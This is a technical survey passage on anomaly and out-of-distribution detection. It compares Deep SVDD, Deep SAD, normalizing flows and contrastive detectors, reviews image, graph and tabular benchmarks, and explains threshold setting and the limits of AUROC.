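Deep SAD extends Deep SVDD to training data in which experts have labelled some examples as normal or anomalous. Unlabelled and normal examples contribute their squared distance from the centre, as before. A known anomaly contributes

$$\frac{1}{\lVert f(x)-c\rVert^2}$$

ILCOC's negative-suppression loss uses the same formula, so its push away from the centre also weakens with distance. *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* reports that training diverged when the loss used the negative squared distance instead, which has no lower limit. A hinge loss, which stops pushing beyond a fixed distance, was hard to optimise and gave worse results.

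Deep SAD applies the formula to known anomalies that the detector should reject, while ILCOC applies it to images from other classes in the same task, each of which is normal for another of the system's classifiers. A detector trained on only those classes may still accept images from an unknown class.

The inverse distance also penalizes collapse. If 1% of the training examples are known anomalies, a constant network's lowest possible average loss is about 0.2, which it reaches by putting every example at a squared distance of about 0.1. A network that separates the anomalies from the other examples can get much closer to zero.

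Deep SAD's loss doesn't ensure that the embeddings of anomalies have high entropy, although the paper says they should, because anomalies can differ from normal data in many ways. A network could map every known anomaly to the same distant point, where the loss would be small and the entropy of their embeddings as low as possible. This can happen because the squared distance sets only an upper limit on entropy, so reducing the distance forces entropy to be low, but increasing it allows high entropy without requiring it.

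*ESAD* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2020) criticises Deep SAD for pursuing its two aims one after the other. It trains an encoder, a decoder and a second encoder together. One loss trains the decoder to reconstruct normal images, another trains the second encoder to give them embeddings near zero, and a third keeps the two encoders' outputs similar. The anomaly score combines the reconstruction error with the length of the second encoder's embedding.

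On CIFAR-10, this raised the AUROC from 81.9% to 88.5% when labelled anomalies made up a fifth of the training set, and from 60.9% to 78.8% when there were none. The gain was larger without labelled anomalies, so most of the improvement must come from the change in architecture and score, not from a better use of anomalies.

Huang and colleagues derive their objective by maximising the difference between the distributions of normal and anomalous data, and conclude that mutual information and low entropy should have equal weight. For normal data, the objective is I(X;Z) − H(Z), where I(X;Z) is the mutual information between the input X and its embedding Z, and H(Z) is the entropy of the embedding. Since I(X;Z) equals H(Z) − H(Z|X), where H(Z|X) is the entropy that remains once the input is known, H(Z) cancels and the objective no longer favours compact embeddings. The derivation therefore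 doesn't explain why the method works, although the losses they train with do favour compactness.

### When the distance is also a density

For one kind of network, the Deep SVDD distance has an exact interpretation as a probability density. A normalizing flow is an invertible network f that models the density of its training data by mapping the data to a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian. If $p_B$ is the density of the simple distribution, the density of the data is

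$$p(x)=p_B(f(x))\,\lvert\det J(x)\rvert$$

Here J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs. The absolute value of the determinant of J(x) is the factor by which the network scales volume near x. In a uniformly scaling flow, this factor has the same value κ for every input.

*On Uniformly Scaling Flows* takes a Gaussian with mean c and a variance of ½ in every direction as the simple distribution. Its density is proportional to $e^{-\lVert z-c\rVert^2}$, so taking the negative logarithm gives

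$$-\ln p(x)=\lVert f(x)-c\rVert^2-\ln\kappa+\text{constant}$$

Maximum-likelihood training minimises the average negative log-likelihood over the training data. The first term is the Deep SVDD distance, and −ln κ is a volume term that depends only on the network's weights. If the network shrinks its inputs towards a point, κ approaches zero and the volume term grows without limit.

In the earlier network with a weight and a bias, f(x) = wx + b, the stretching factor is |w|, so the volume term makes the loss infinite when the network collapses to w = 0. With the same centre and normal inputs as before, the loss is now lowest at w = 4.33 and b = −7.66. The normal input at 1.8 then scores 0.75, and an input at 6 scores 300. The volume term opposes weight decay, which favours small weights.

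The volume term also shows that Deep SAD's account leaves out the entropy of the embeddings. For a uniformly scaling flow, this entropy equals the entropy of the data plus ln κ, so minimising the loss means minimising the average squared distance *minus* the entropy of the embeddings. Training therefore keeps the embeddings as spread out as possible for a given average distance, whereas nothing in Deep SVDD's loss stops them from shrinking. Lee and colleagues also drop this entropy from their derivation of Deep-MCDD by treating it as a constant, although it changes during training.

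The identity requires an invertible network with a constant stretching factor, so the embedding must have as many coordinates as the input. Ordinary Deep SVDD networks compress a CIFAR-10 image from 3,072 numbers to 128, so their distances don't give densities. Even for a flow, the distance ranks inputs by the model's estimate of the density, which may be wrong.

### What the experiments with flows show

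*On Uniformly Scaling Flows* also proves that a network can make the Deep SVDD loss as small as desired while ranking inputs in exactly the wrong order. The function in its example maps rarer inputs closer to the centre, then scales all the distances down. A standard Deep SVDD network couldn't compute this function, because doubling the input to a ReLU network without biases doubles the embedding, whereas the function halves it. The proof doesn't show that reversed rankings are common in practice.

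A test on artificial data compared the rankings with the true density, which was known because the data came from two overlapping Gaussian distributions with different shapes, in 2 to 128 dimensions. With the uniformly scaling flow, distance from the centre followed the true density closely in every case. With a flow whose stretching factor varied, this no longer held at 128 dimensions. With Deep SVDD, distance showed little relation to density even in two dimensions.

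The larger experiments used three existing detectors of industrial defects, each of which fits a flow to features from a pretrained network. In each detector, layers with a constant stretching factor replaced those whose factor varied. The table gives AUROCs in percent for flagging defective images, with standard deviations over three runs. VisA is a collection of product photographs similar to MVTec.

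| Dataset | Stretching factor | FastFlow | U-Flow | CFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec | Varies | 91.3 ± 1.5 | 92.7 ± 4.6 | 72.5 ± 12.8 |
| MVTec | Constant | 91.0 ± 0.9 | 94.5 ± 0.6 | 90.8 ± 1.1 |
| VisA | Varies | 88.0 ± 1.7 | 84.6 ± 6.7 | 82.5 ± 8.3 |
| VisA | Constant | 87.7 ± 0.6 | 85.6 ± 0.6 | 88.4 ± 0.9 |

The clearest benefit is stability. CFlow improved greatly on MVTec partly because its original version was unreliable. On metal nuts, the original averaged 32.6%, with a standard deviation of 42.6 points, while the new version averaged 99.3%. Results got worse for some products, and FastFlow's AUROC for cables fell from 91.8% to 71.0%.

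The new version also contained extra layers that mix the features. Without them, FastFlow's average on MVTec fell by about 7 points, so a constant stretching factor alone isn't enough. The experiments show that a good detector can include the volume term, but they compare flows only with other flows, so they don't show how much the term would improve Deep SVDD on images.

### What a common framework explains

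Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, describe about 30 methods with one training objective:

$$\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell\big(s_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)+\mathcal{R}$$

Here $s_\theta$ is the model's output, ℓ is the loss applied to it, $y_i$ is the label (normal or anomalous), if there is one, and $\mathcal{R}$ is a regulariser, which limits what the model can learn. The other choices are which features the model uses and whether it keeps one setting of its parameters or a range of plausible ones.

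The framework compares detectors by their loss, model and features. Kernel SVDD and soft-boundary Deep SVDD share a loss and a spherical model, and differ mainly in their features. Deep SAD keeps the model and features of one-class Deep SVDD and changes only the loss. These comparisons make it easier to see which ideas might transfer between methods. For example, researchers added labelled anomalies and multiple spheres to kernel SVDD before others did the same with neural networks.

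The review also contains an exact link between distance and density. With a Gaussian kernel, the squared distance from an input to the average of the training data in the kernel's feature space is

$$\lVert\phi(x)-\mu\rVert^2=\text{constant}-\frac{2}{n}\sum_i k(x,x_i)$$

The sum of kernel values between an input and the training points is a kernel density estimate, apart from its scale. The kernel version of the one-class Deep SVDD score therefore ranks inputs exactly as kernel density estimation does. This equivalence no longer holds with a learned neural network, because the network can map a rare input to the centre.

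Another result explains why SVDD minimises the size of its sphere. Suppose anomalies are spread evenly over a bounded input space, and the loss for missing one is $R^2$ minus its squared distance from the centre. The average loss is then at most $R^2$, the quantity that SVDD minimises. The bound can be very loose. For a circle of radius 1 in a 10 by 10 square, the average loss is 0.016 and the bound is 1.

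The argument is weaker for Deep SVDD, which measures its radius in embedding space. A network can shrink the radius by shrinking every embedding, so the loss falls to zero even if the detector accepts every anomaly. The framework includes protection against collapse as a form of regularisation, but doesn't specify which kinds work.

The framework also leaves out several methods covered earlier. Nearest-neighbour detectors have no training objective of this kind. IsoMax and Deep-MCDD use labels for several normal classes, whereas the framework's labels mark only normal and anomalous data. Ruff and colleagues acknowledge that OOD detection has these additional labels, but regard the detection problem itself as the same. The objective also describes one model at a time, so it does not address whether separately trained classifiers are comparable.

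Methods that are close in the framework can still perform very differently, so similar formulas are a poor guide to which detector will work better on a particular dataset. In the review's tests on damaged digits, kernel SVDD had an AUROC of 100% for detecting changes in brightness, while a deep one-class classifier had 13.7%. On photographs of screws from MVTec, kernel SVDD had 8.6% and the deep classifier had 86.9%.

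### Which links are exact

Someone building a detector can rely on an exact relation between two detectors' formulas as long as its conditions hold. If the relation depends on further assumptions, they need to check those against the data. They can also use an analogy between formulas to come up with a method, but they need other grounds to justify it.

| Link | Type | Conditions or limits |
|---|---|---|
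| SimCLR loss and a softmax of squared distances | Exact | Similarity is the cosine |
| Energy score with one class and Deep SVDD score | Exact, with the sign reversed | The logit is the negative squared distance |
| Deep SAD's term for anomalies and negative suppression | Exact formula | The images it applies to differ |
| Distance from the kernel average and kernel density | Exact ranking | Gaussian kernel |
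| Flow likelihood and Deep SVDD distance plus a volume term | Exact | Invertible network, constant stretching factor, Gaussian with variance ½ |
| Classifier-contrastive loss and two-class cross-entropy | Exact in the limit | The scale approaches infinity |
| Deep SVDD and low entropy of the embeddings | Needs an assumption | Gaussian embeddings; otherwise only a ceiling |
| Small SVDD sphere and few missed anomalies | Needs an assumption | Anomalies spread evenly over a bounded space |
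| Deep SAD and high entropy of anomalies | Analogy | Distant embeddings can still be close together |
| IsoMax's entropy and the entropy of embeddings | Analogy | One describes labels for an input, the other positions of many inputs |

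## Comparing detectors and setting the threshold

Besides the detector, a published AUROC depends on the network that supplied the embeddings, how long that network trained, which settings the researchers tried and which inputs they tested. If two papers differ in any of these, the method with the higher score may not be the better one.

### Running a fair comparison

Detectors that only score inputs using an already trained network are the easiest to compare, because they can all use the same network. Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested their detector and 11 others on the same three CIFAR-10 networks. Deep SVDD and CSI need their own training, so in a fair test they should start from the same weights as the other detectors, use the same images and get a similar amount of computation and tuning.

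Tuning a detector on the test outliers uses information that won't be available in deployment. For the CIFAR tests in OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues therefore choose settings using 20 Tiny-ImageNet classes that they leave out of the final test. They also leave out the classes used for outlier exposure. In the first version of OpenOOD, those classes overlapped with the test classes, which turned part of the task into ordinary classification.

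Pasarkar and Dieng tune their settings on images of random noise, so they don't need real outliers. But noise looks so unlike a photograph that settings chosen this way may work poorly on a new class that resembles the known ones.

A comparison also needs both near (hard) and far (easy) outliers. For the CIFAR datasets, Zhang and colleagues sorted the test sets into these groups by content. Sorting by content is ambiguous for ImageNet because it has 1,000 varied classes, so they sorted its test sets by how well existing detectors did on them. Part of the gap between near and far results on ImageNet therefore comes from how the groups were chosen. The near group consists of SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from 980 other ImageNet categories, and NINCO, with 5,879 hand-picked images.

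Repeated training runs show which differences between detectors are large enough to matter. On the near sets for CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis detector averaged 84.2% over three runs and ODIN averaged 82.9%, but their standard deviations were 2.4 and 1.9 points, so the difference is no reason to prefer either. Zhang and colleagues did not repeat the training runs on the full ImageNet, so small differences there are even less reliable.

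The last precaution is to check that test images meant to be unfamiliar don't contain known classes, and that test inputs don't also appear in the training data. Besides the Tiny-ImageNet overlaps, Zhang and colleagues removed 1,305 scene photographs that contained known classes. *Adapting prior-data fitted networks for tabular anomaly detection* (Bershtman and Cohen, 2026) reports a leak into the training data in the official code for ADBench, a popular collection of tabular datasets. The code duplicates the rows of the twelve smallest datasets before splitting them, so most of their test rows have an identical copy in the training set. A nearest-neighbour detector can then give a test row a distance of zero simply because it has stored that copy.

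### What the image benchmarks found

The table gives some of Zhang and colleagues' AUROCs, in percent, for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. ASH removes the weaker activations and rescales the rest before the network computes the logits. LogitNorm scales the logit vector to a fixed length during training, so that enlarging the logits no longer reduces the loss.

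| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Energy score | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |
| LogitNorm | 92.3 | 96.7 | 74.6 | 91.5 |
| CSI | 89.5 | 92.0 | – | – |
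| Outlier exposure | 94.8 | 96.0 | – | – |

CIFAR-10 results are a poor guide to choosing a detector for ImageNet. ASH is the worst detector in the table on CIFAR-10 and the best on ImageNet. Nearest neighbours beat top probability on CIFAR-10 but score 5 points lower than it on the near ImageNet images.

Outlier exposure has the best near result on CIFAR-10, but its training outliers resembled Tiny-ImageNet, one of the two near test sets, even though the classes did not overlap. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, its near AUROC was only slightly higher than that of top probability (84.8% versus 83.3%), and its far AUROC was lower (89.0% versus 90.1%).

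CSI was slightly better than top probability at detection on CIFAR-10, but its classifier was right only 91.2% of the time, against 95.1% with ordinary training. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy was 61.6%, against 77.3%. Tack and colleagues had reported 94.8% on CIFAR-10 for their supervised version, so these runs may not show CSI at its best. Zhang and colleagues lacked the computing power to train it on ImageNet, a limit that builders may also face.

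### How training changes which detector works

The training method can also favour one detector over another. AugMix, which trains a classifier on blends of altered copies of each image, raised the near-ImageNet AUROC by 4.0 points for ASH and by 1.5 for top probability. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested this dependence by applying 21 detectors to each of 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but with different methods. Their eight test sets included near and far photographs, "extreme" images of digits and clothes, and synthetic images for testing specific weaknesses, such as a response to sensor failure.

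A classifier's accuracy is a poor guide to its performance as a detector, though researchers often assume the two improve together. Averaged over the 21 detectors, AUROC rose with accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the ordinary ResNet-50, and fell slightly above that accuracy. Both correlations were weak (0.38 below that point and −0.08 above it).

The type of test image explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The pairing of network and detector explained another 21%, far more than either did alone. A benchmark needs more than one network to measure the effect of this pairing.

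SCALE, which rescales activations much as ASH does, had the best average rank, 5.2 out of 21. But it worked best on networks with ordinary training and lost much of its advantage on some others. Training on blends of two images, for example, changes the activations that SCALE relies on. GRAM, which compares the correlations between an input's features with those in the training data, had an average rank of 6.5 and varied less. Krumpl and colleagues therefore recommend detectors based on distances or feature statistics for networks with heavily modified training.

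GRAM needs a further check before anyone follows that advice. In an ImageNet test with an ordinary ResNet-50, Zhang and colleagues measured its AUROC at only 61.7% on near images and 79.7% on far ones, among the lowest in their benchmark. GRAM's good rank in the later study is probably due largely to the extreme and synthetic images, which the ImageNet test doesn't include.

Krumpl and colleagues also split the familiar images into those the classifier got right and those it got wrong. Top probability separated the correctly classified images from OOD images with an AUROC of 90.7%, but the misclassified ones with only 67.7%. For nearest neighbours the figures were 89.1% and 84.0%. If the classifier's accuracy were 76%, top probability's AUROC over all the familiar images would be about 85%. Leaving misclassified images out of a benchmark therefore inflates the AUROC of scores that depend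 on the classifier's confidence, and the benchmark's results aren't comparable with those of one that includes them.

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) is one benchmark that leaves them out. It compares 22 scores, including predictive entropy, on a small convolutional network trained from scratch and on a pretrained vision transformer. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used four training datasets, ran each configuration five times, and chose all settings using only in-distribution data. They used CLIP to measure how far each OOD set was from the training data and sorted the sets into near, middle and far. They ranked the scores by the errors among accepted inputs as the system accepts more inputs, and looked for groups of scores whose results were too close to tell apart.

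On the convolutional networks, the energy score and the largest logit performed best most often on near sets. On the middle and far sets, the best scores more often used the embedding's position relative to the class averages or to the boundaries between classes. On the transformers, the best scores for the middle and far sets tended to measure how much of an embedding lies outside the main directions of the training embeddings. Predictive entropy did not often perform best on either kind of network.

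Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier link these differences to neural collapse, in which training pulls each class's embeddings tightly around their average while the classes stay apart. (This is different from the collapse that can ruin a Deep SVDD network.) They used eight measurements of neural collapse to predict a shortlist of suitable scores for a new network, without any OOD data. Their method learned from one convolutional architecture and then made shortlists for another. The best score on each shortlist came 55–80% closer to the best available score than the strongest single fixed choice did.

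That result overstates the practical benefit. A shortlist held about 8 of the 22 scores, and the evaluation counted only the best-performing score on the list, which a builder without OOD data couldn't identify. Random shortlists of the same size achieved more than half of the improvement. On ImageNet networks and fine-tuned transformers, the predicted shortlists were about as good as random ones.

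### Anomaly and OOD detectors on the same graphs

Image benchmarks usually test anomaly detectors and OOD detectors separately. In *Unifying Unsupervised Graph-Level Anomaly Detection and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested 18 methods of both kinds on the same 35 datasets of graphs, such as molecules represented by their atoms and bonds. Four datasets contain natural anomalies, such as molecules with unexpected biological activity, and eleven treat one class as anomalous. Ten take their OOD graphs from another dataset, and the other ten use OOD graphs that differ in a property such as molecule size.

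| Method | Designed for | Average AUROC | Average rank of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGNET | Anomaly detection | 75.9% | 3.4 |
| CVTGAD | Anomaly detection | 71.1% | 3.7 |
| GOOD-D | OOD detection | 71.1% | 4.1 |
| OCGTL | Anomaly detection | 73.1% | 5.4 |
| OCGIN | Anomaly detection | 66.0% | 7.3 |
| Contrastive features with a one-class support vector machine | Either | 61.3% | 10.8 |

The leading methods from each field also did well on the other field's datasets, so methods from both fields are worth considering when building a detector. No method came first on more than 12 datasets.

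OCGIN trains a graph network with the Deep SVDD loss, and GOOD-D uses contrastive learning. GOOD-D's 5-point lead is consistent with the results on images. But learning contrastive features and then fitting a separate one-class detector did worse than OCGIN on graphs, though it works well on photographs.

The two averages in the table, AUROC and rank, can order detectors differently. OCGTL has a higher average AUROC than CVTGAD but a worse average rank, largely because of a few lopsided results. On one dataset with a change in molecule size, OCGTL scored 97.4% and CVTGAD 50.4%. A win that large raises the average AUROC considerably but improves the average rank no more than a narrow win would. For someone who expects changes in size, the results on those datasets are more useful than either average.

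All these figures are optimistic, because Wang and colleagues searched for each method's best settings on the test set itself to estimate the highest performance the method could reach. This can favour methods with many settings. Some test sets are also very small. One has only ten anomalous graphs, so each one accounts for a tenth of the AUROC.

They then added OOD graphs to the training data, in proportions from 10% to 30%. Most methods got worse as the proportion rose, though some barely changed.

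### Deep SVDD against simple methods on tables

Bershtman and Cohen ran the broadest recent test of Deep SVDD on tabular data, comparing 18 methods on 47 ADBench datasets with five random splits each, after fixing the leak. They used recommended settings and did not tune any method for a particular dataset. The training data contained only normal rows in the clean version of the test and included anomalies at the same rate as the full dataset in the contaminated version.

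The table gives average AUROCs in percent, with average ranks in brackets. The local outlier factor compares the density of points around an input with the density around its neighbours.

| Method | Clean training data | Contaminated training data |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 85.1 (4.4) | 73.9 (7.8) |
| Local outlier factor | 82.9 (6.2) | 65.4 (11.8) |
| Isolation forest | 79.6 (8.4) | 76.4 (7.2) |
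| One-class support vector machine | 75.6 (10.8) | 70.1 (11.4) |
| Deep SVDD | 74.7 (11.8) | 70.9 (11.4) |
| FOCUS | 85.9 (4.9) | 80.0 (5.9) |

With clean data, Deep SVDD scores 10 points lower than a nearest-neighbour detector, which needs no training. When the data contains anomalies, Deep SVDD's score drops less, because the nearest-neighbour detector stores the anomalies and then accepts others like them. Isolation forest beats Deep SVDD in both cases, so there is little reason to start with Deep SVDD on tabular data.

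FOCUS, Bershtman and Cohen's own method, reuses the central idea of Deep SVDD. It starts from TabPFN, a transformer pretrained on artificial tables, and pulls the embeddings of the training rows towards a fixed centre for two epochs. It then scores new rows by their nearest neighbours rather than their distance from the centre. Pulling the embeddings together added only 0.7 points on clean data and 0.3 on contaminated data. Most of the gain on contaminated data came from the rest of the method, which also gives less weight to training rows that look isolated.

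The choice of datasets may favour nearest neighbours. Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues (2026), in *MacrOData*, argue that most ADBench anomalies differ from normal rows in many columns at once, much as rows with added random noise would. Detectors that measure distance over all the columns find such anomalies easily. The MacrOData benchmark contains 2,446 datasets, 1,646 of them real. To exclude impossible tasks, they kept a real dataset only if a classifier trained with labelled anomalies could detect its anomalies to some extent.

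On this larger collection, the local outlier factor had a slightly better average rank than nearest neighbours, 6.2 against 6.7 among 14 methods. Isolation forest dropped to 9.6. OutFormer, a network pretrained to detect outliers in tables, and an ensemble of Gaussian mixture models ranked best, at 4.8 and 4.9.

Ding and colleagues did not test Deep SVDD, but the neural networks they trained separately on each dataset generally did worse than many classical methods. The results varied widely with the settings. The researchers averaged over several settings instead of reporting the best one, so their figures are closer to what someone building a detector without labelled anomalies can expect.

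### The comparison nobody has run

None of these six studies tests all three families of detector.

| Study | Scores from a classifier's output | Deep SVDD or a version of it | Contrastive detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes, but not plain entropy | No | CSI |
| Krumpl and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier | Yes, including entropy | No | No |
| Wang and colleagues | No | OCGIN | GOOD-D |
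| Bershtman and Cohen | No | Yes | No |
| Ding and colleagues | No | No | One, for tables |

Combining results from different rows doesn't fill the gap. On CIFAR-10, Deep SVDD was tested with one normal class and the entropy detectors with all ten classes as normal, so an AUROC of 65% on the first task isn't comparable to 88% on the second.

A builder with labelled classes can run a small version of the missing comparison by computing three scores from the embeddings of one frozen pretrained network. The first is the predictive entropy of a linear classifier trained on the embeddings. The second comes from a small Deep SVDD network trained on them without labels. The third comes from adding a contrastively trained layer and applying nearest neighbours to its output. Nearest neighbours on the original embeddings should serve as the baseline. Because the classifier uses labels and Deep SVDD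 doesn't, the comparison shows which detector suits the available data, not which idea is better in general.

### Setting the first threshold

Choosing a threshold requires normal inputs held out from training. Training inputs usually get lower anomaly scores than new ones, so a threshold based on them would cause too many false alarms. Inputs from the same patient, machine or camera should either all be used for training or all be held out. Otherwise the held-out inputs are too similar to the training data.

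With few held-out inputs, setting the threshold just above 95% of their scores gives an average false alarm rate higher than the intended 5%. In the toy example at the start, nineteen of the twenty in-distribution scores were at most 38, so the threshold would be just above 38. A new normal input is equally likely to take any of the 21 places in the ranking that includes it, and two of those places are above 38, so the average false alarm rate is 2/21, or 9.5%.

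A small correction fixes this. With n held-out scores and a target rate α, sort the scores from lowest to highest and put the threshold just above number

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. For the toy detector, k is 20, so the threshold goes above the stray score of 60. With 999 held-out inputs and a 5% target, k is 950.

The rule keeps the average false alarm rate at or below the target if future normal inputs come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. The rate for any one threshold still varies, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points for 999 held-out inputs and about 2.2 for 99. Stricter targets need more data because k can't exceed n. A 5% target needs at least 19 held-out inputs, and a 0.1% target needs at least 999.

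Undetected anomalies in the held-out set can also make the threshold too high when the target false-alarm rate is low. If 1% of the held-out inputs are anomalies with the highest scores, a threshold set for 0.1% false alarms will fall among those scores, and the detector will miss most anomalies of that kind.

### Why AUROC doesn't settle the matter

Held-out normal data can be used to estimate the false alarm rate, but not how many anomalies the detector will catch or what share of its alarms will be correct. Suppose 100,000 inputs arrive, 100 of them anomalous, and the detector catches 80 of the anomalies. At a false alarm rate of 5%, it also flags about 4,995 of the 99,900 normal inputs, so only 80 of its 5,075 alarms, or 1.6%, are correct.

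This detector would look excellent in a paper. If the scores of normal and anomalous inputs both follow normal distributions with the same spread, catching 80% of anomalies at a 5% false alarm rate corresponds to an AUROC of 96%. Under the same assumption, a threshold with a false alarm rate of 0.1% would catch 27 of the 100 anomalies and raise about 100 false alarms, so about one alarm in five would be correct.

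The stricter threshold avoids about 4,900 unnecessary checks but misses 53 more anomalies. It is therefore the better choice if one missed anomaly matters less than about 90 unnecessary checks. That could be true for minor defects in a cheap product but is unlikely for tumours.

Two detectors with the same AUROC can also catch very different shares of anomalies at the same false alarm rate. Suppose detector A scores 80% of anomalies above every normal input and the other 20% below every normal input. Detector B scores every anomaly above 80% of the normal inputs and below the remaining 20%. Both have an AUROC of 80%. At a false alarm rate of 5%, A catches 80% of the anomalies and B catches none.

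The ranking of real detectors can also depend on the measure. In a test on bank marketing records, *Revisiting Energy-based Tabular Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports a slightly higher AUROC for the local outlier factor than for Deep SVDD, 65.9% against 65.0%. But Deep SVDD had the larger area under the precision-recall curve, 0.247 against 0.205. This area depends more on whether the highest-scoring inputs are really anomalies, so Deep SVDD may be more useful to someone who can check only a few records.

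The best way for a builder to compare detectors is to calculate how many anomalies each would catch and how many false alarms it would raise at the intended threshold, given the expected rate of anomalies. AUROC is still useful for ruling out detectors that don't work at all.

Flagged inputs also need care in later analysis, because ordinary significance tests assume that inputs were not selected for being unusual. *Post-Anomaly Detection Inference for Deep SVDD* (2026) shows on five tabular datasets that these tests give far too many false positives when applied to anomalies flagged by Deep SVDD. Its corrected test accounts for the selection and keeps the false positive rate close to the target.

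### Inputs that someone has altered

Changes that aren't designed to fool a detector can still cause large errors. In Zhang and colleagues' full-spectrum test, which counts altered ImageNet pictures as familiar, the near AUROC of top probability fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. Training with AugMix raised it to 63.1%. Combining AugMix with a different score gave 69.7%, the best result in that test.

Deliberate changes are harder to handle because an attacker can look for the ones that work. The attacker might disguise an unfamiliar input so that the detector accepts it, or alter familiar inputs so that false alarms overwhelm the people who check them. Inkawhich and colleagues (2023), cited by Zhang and colleagues, found that adding a detector gives attackers another target and that attacks easily defeat existing detectors. If someone gains from deceiving the system, a low anomaly score is therefore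 weak evidence that an input is genuine.

Krumpl and colleagues tested networks that had undergone adversarial training, a common defence in which a classifier is trained on images altered to fool it. These networks classified less accurately than the ordinary ResNet-50, and in that range of accuracy, lower accuracy went with worse detection. The test images were not attacks on the detectors, so the results show a drawback of adversarial training but not whether it protects a detector.

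A useful test of a detector against an attacker has to assume that the attacker knows how the detector computes its score. Attacks aimed only at the classifier aren't enough, since they may leave the anomaly score high. Tests with random noise or blur aren't enough either, because random changes seldom reveal a detector's worst errors. The test also needs far more examples than the 20 altered stop signs in the original Deep SVDD experiments.

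Zhang and colleagues warn that attackers may be able to recover private information about the training data from detectors that store its embeddings, such as nearest-neighbour detectors.
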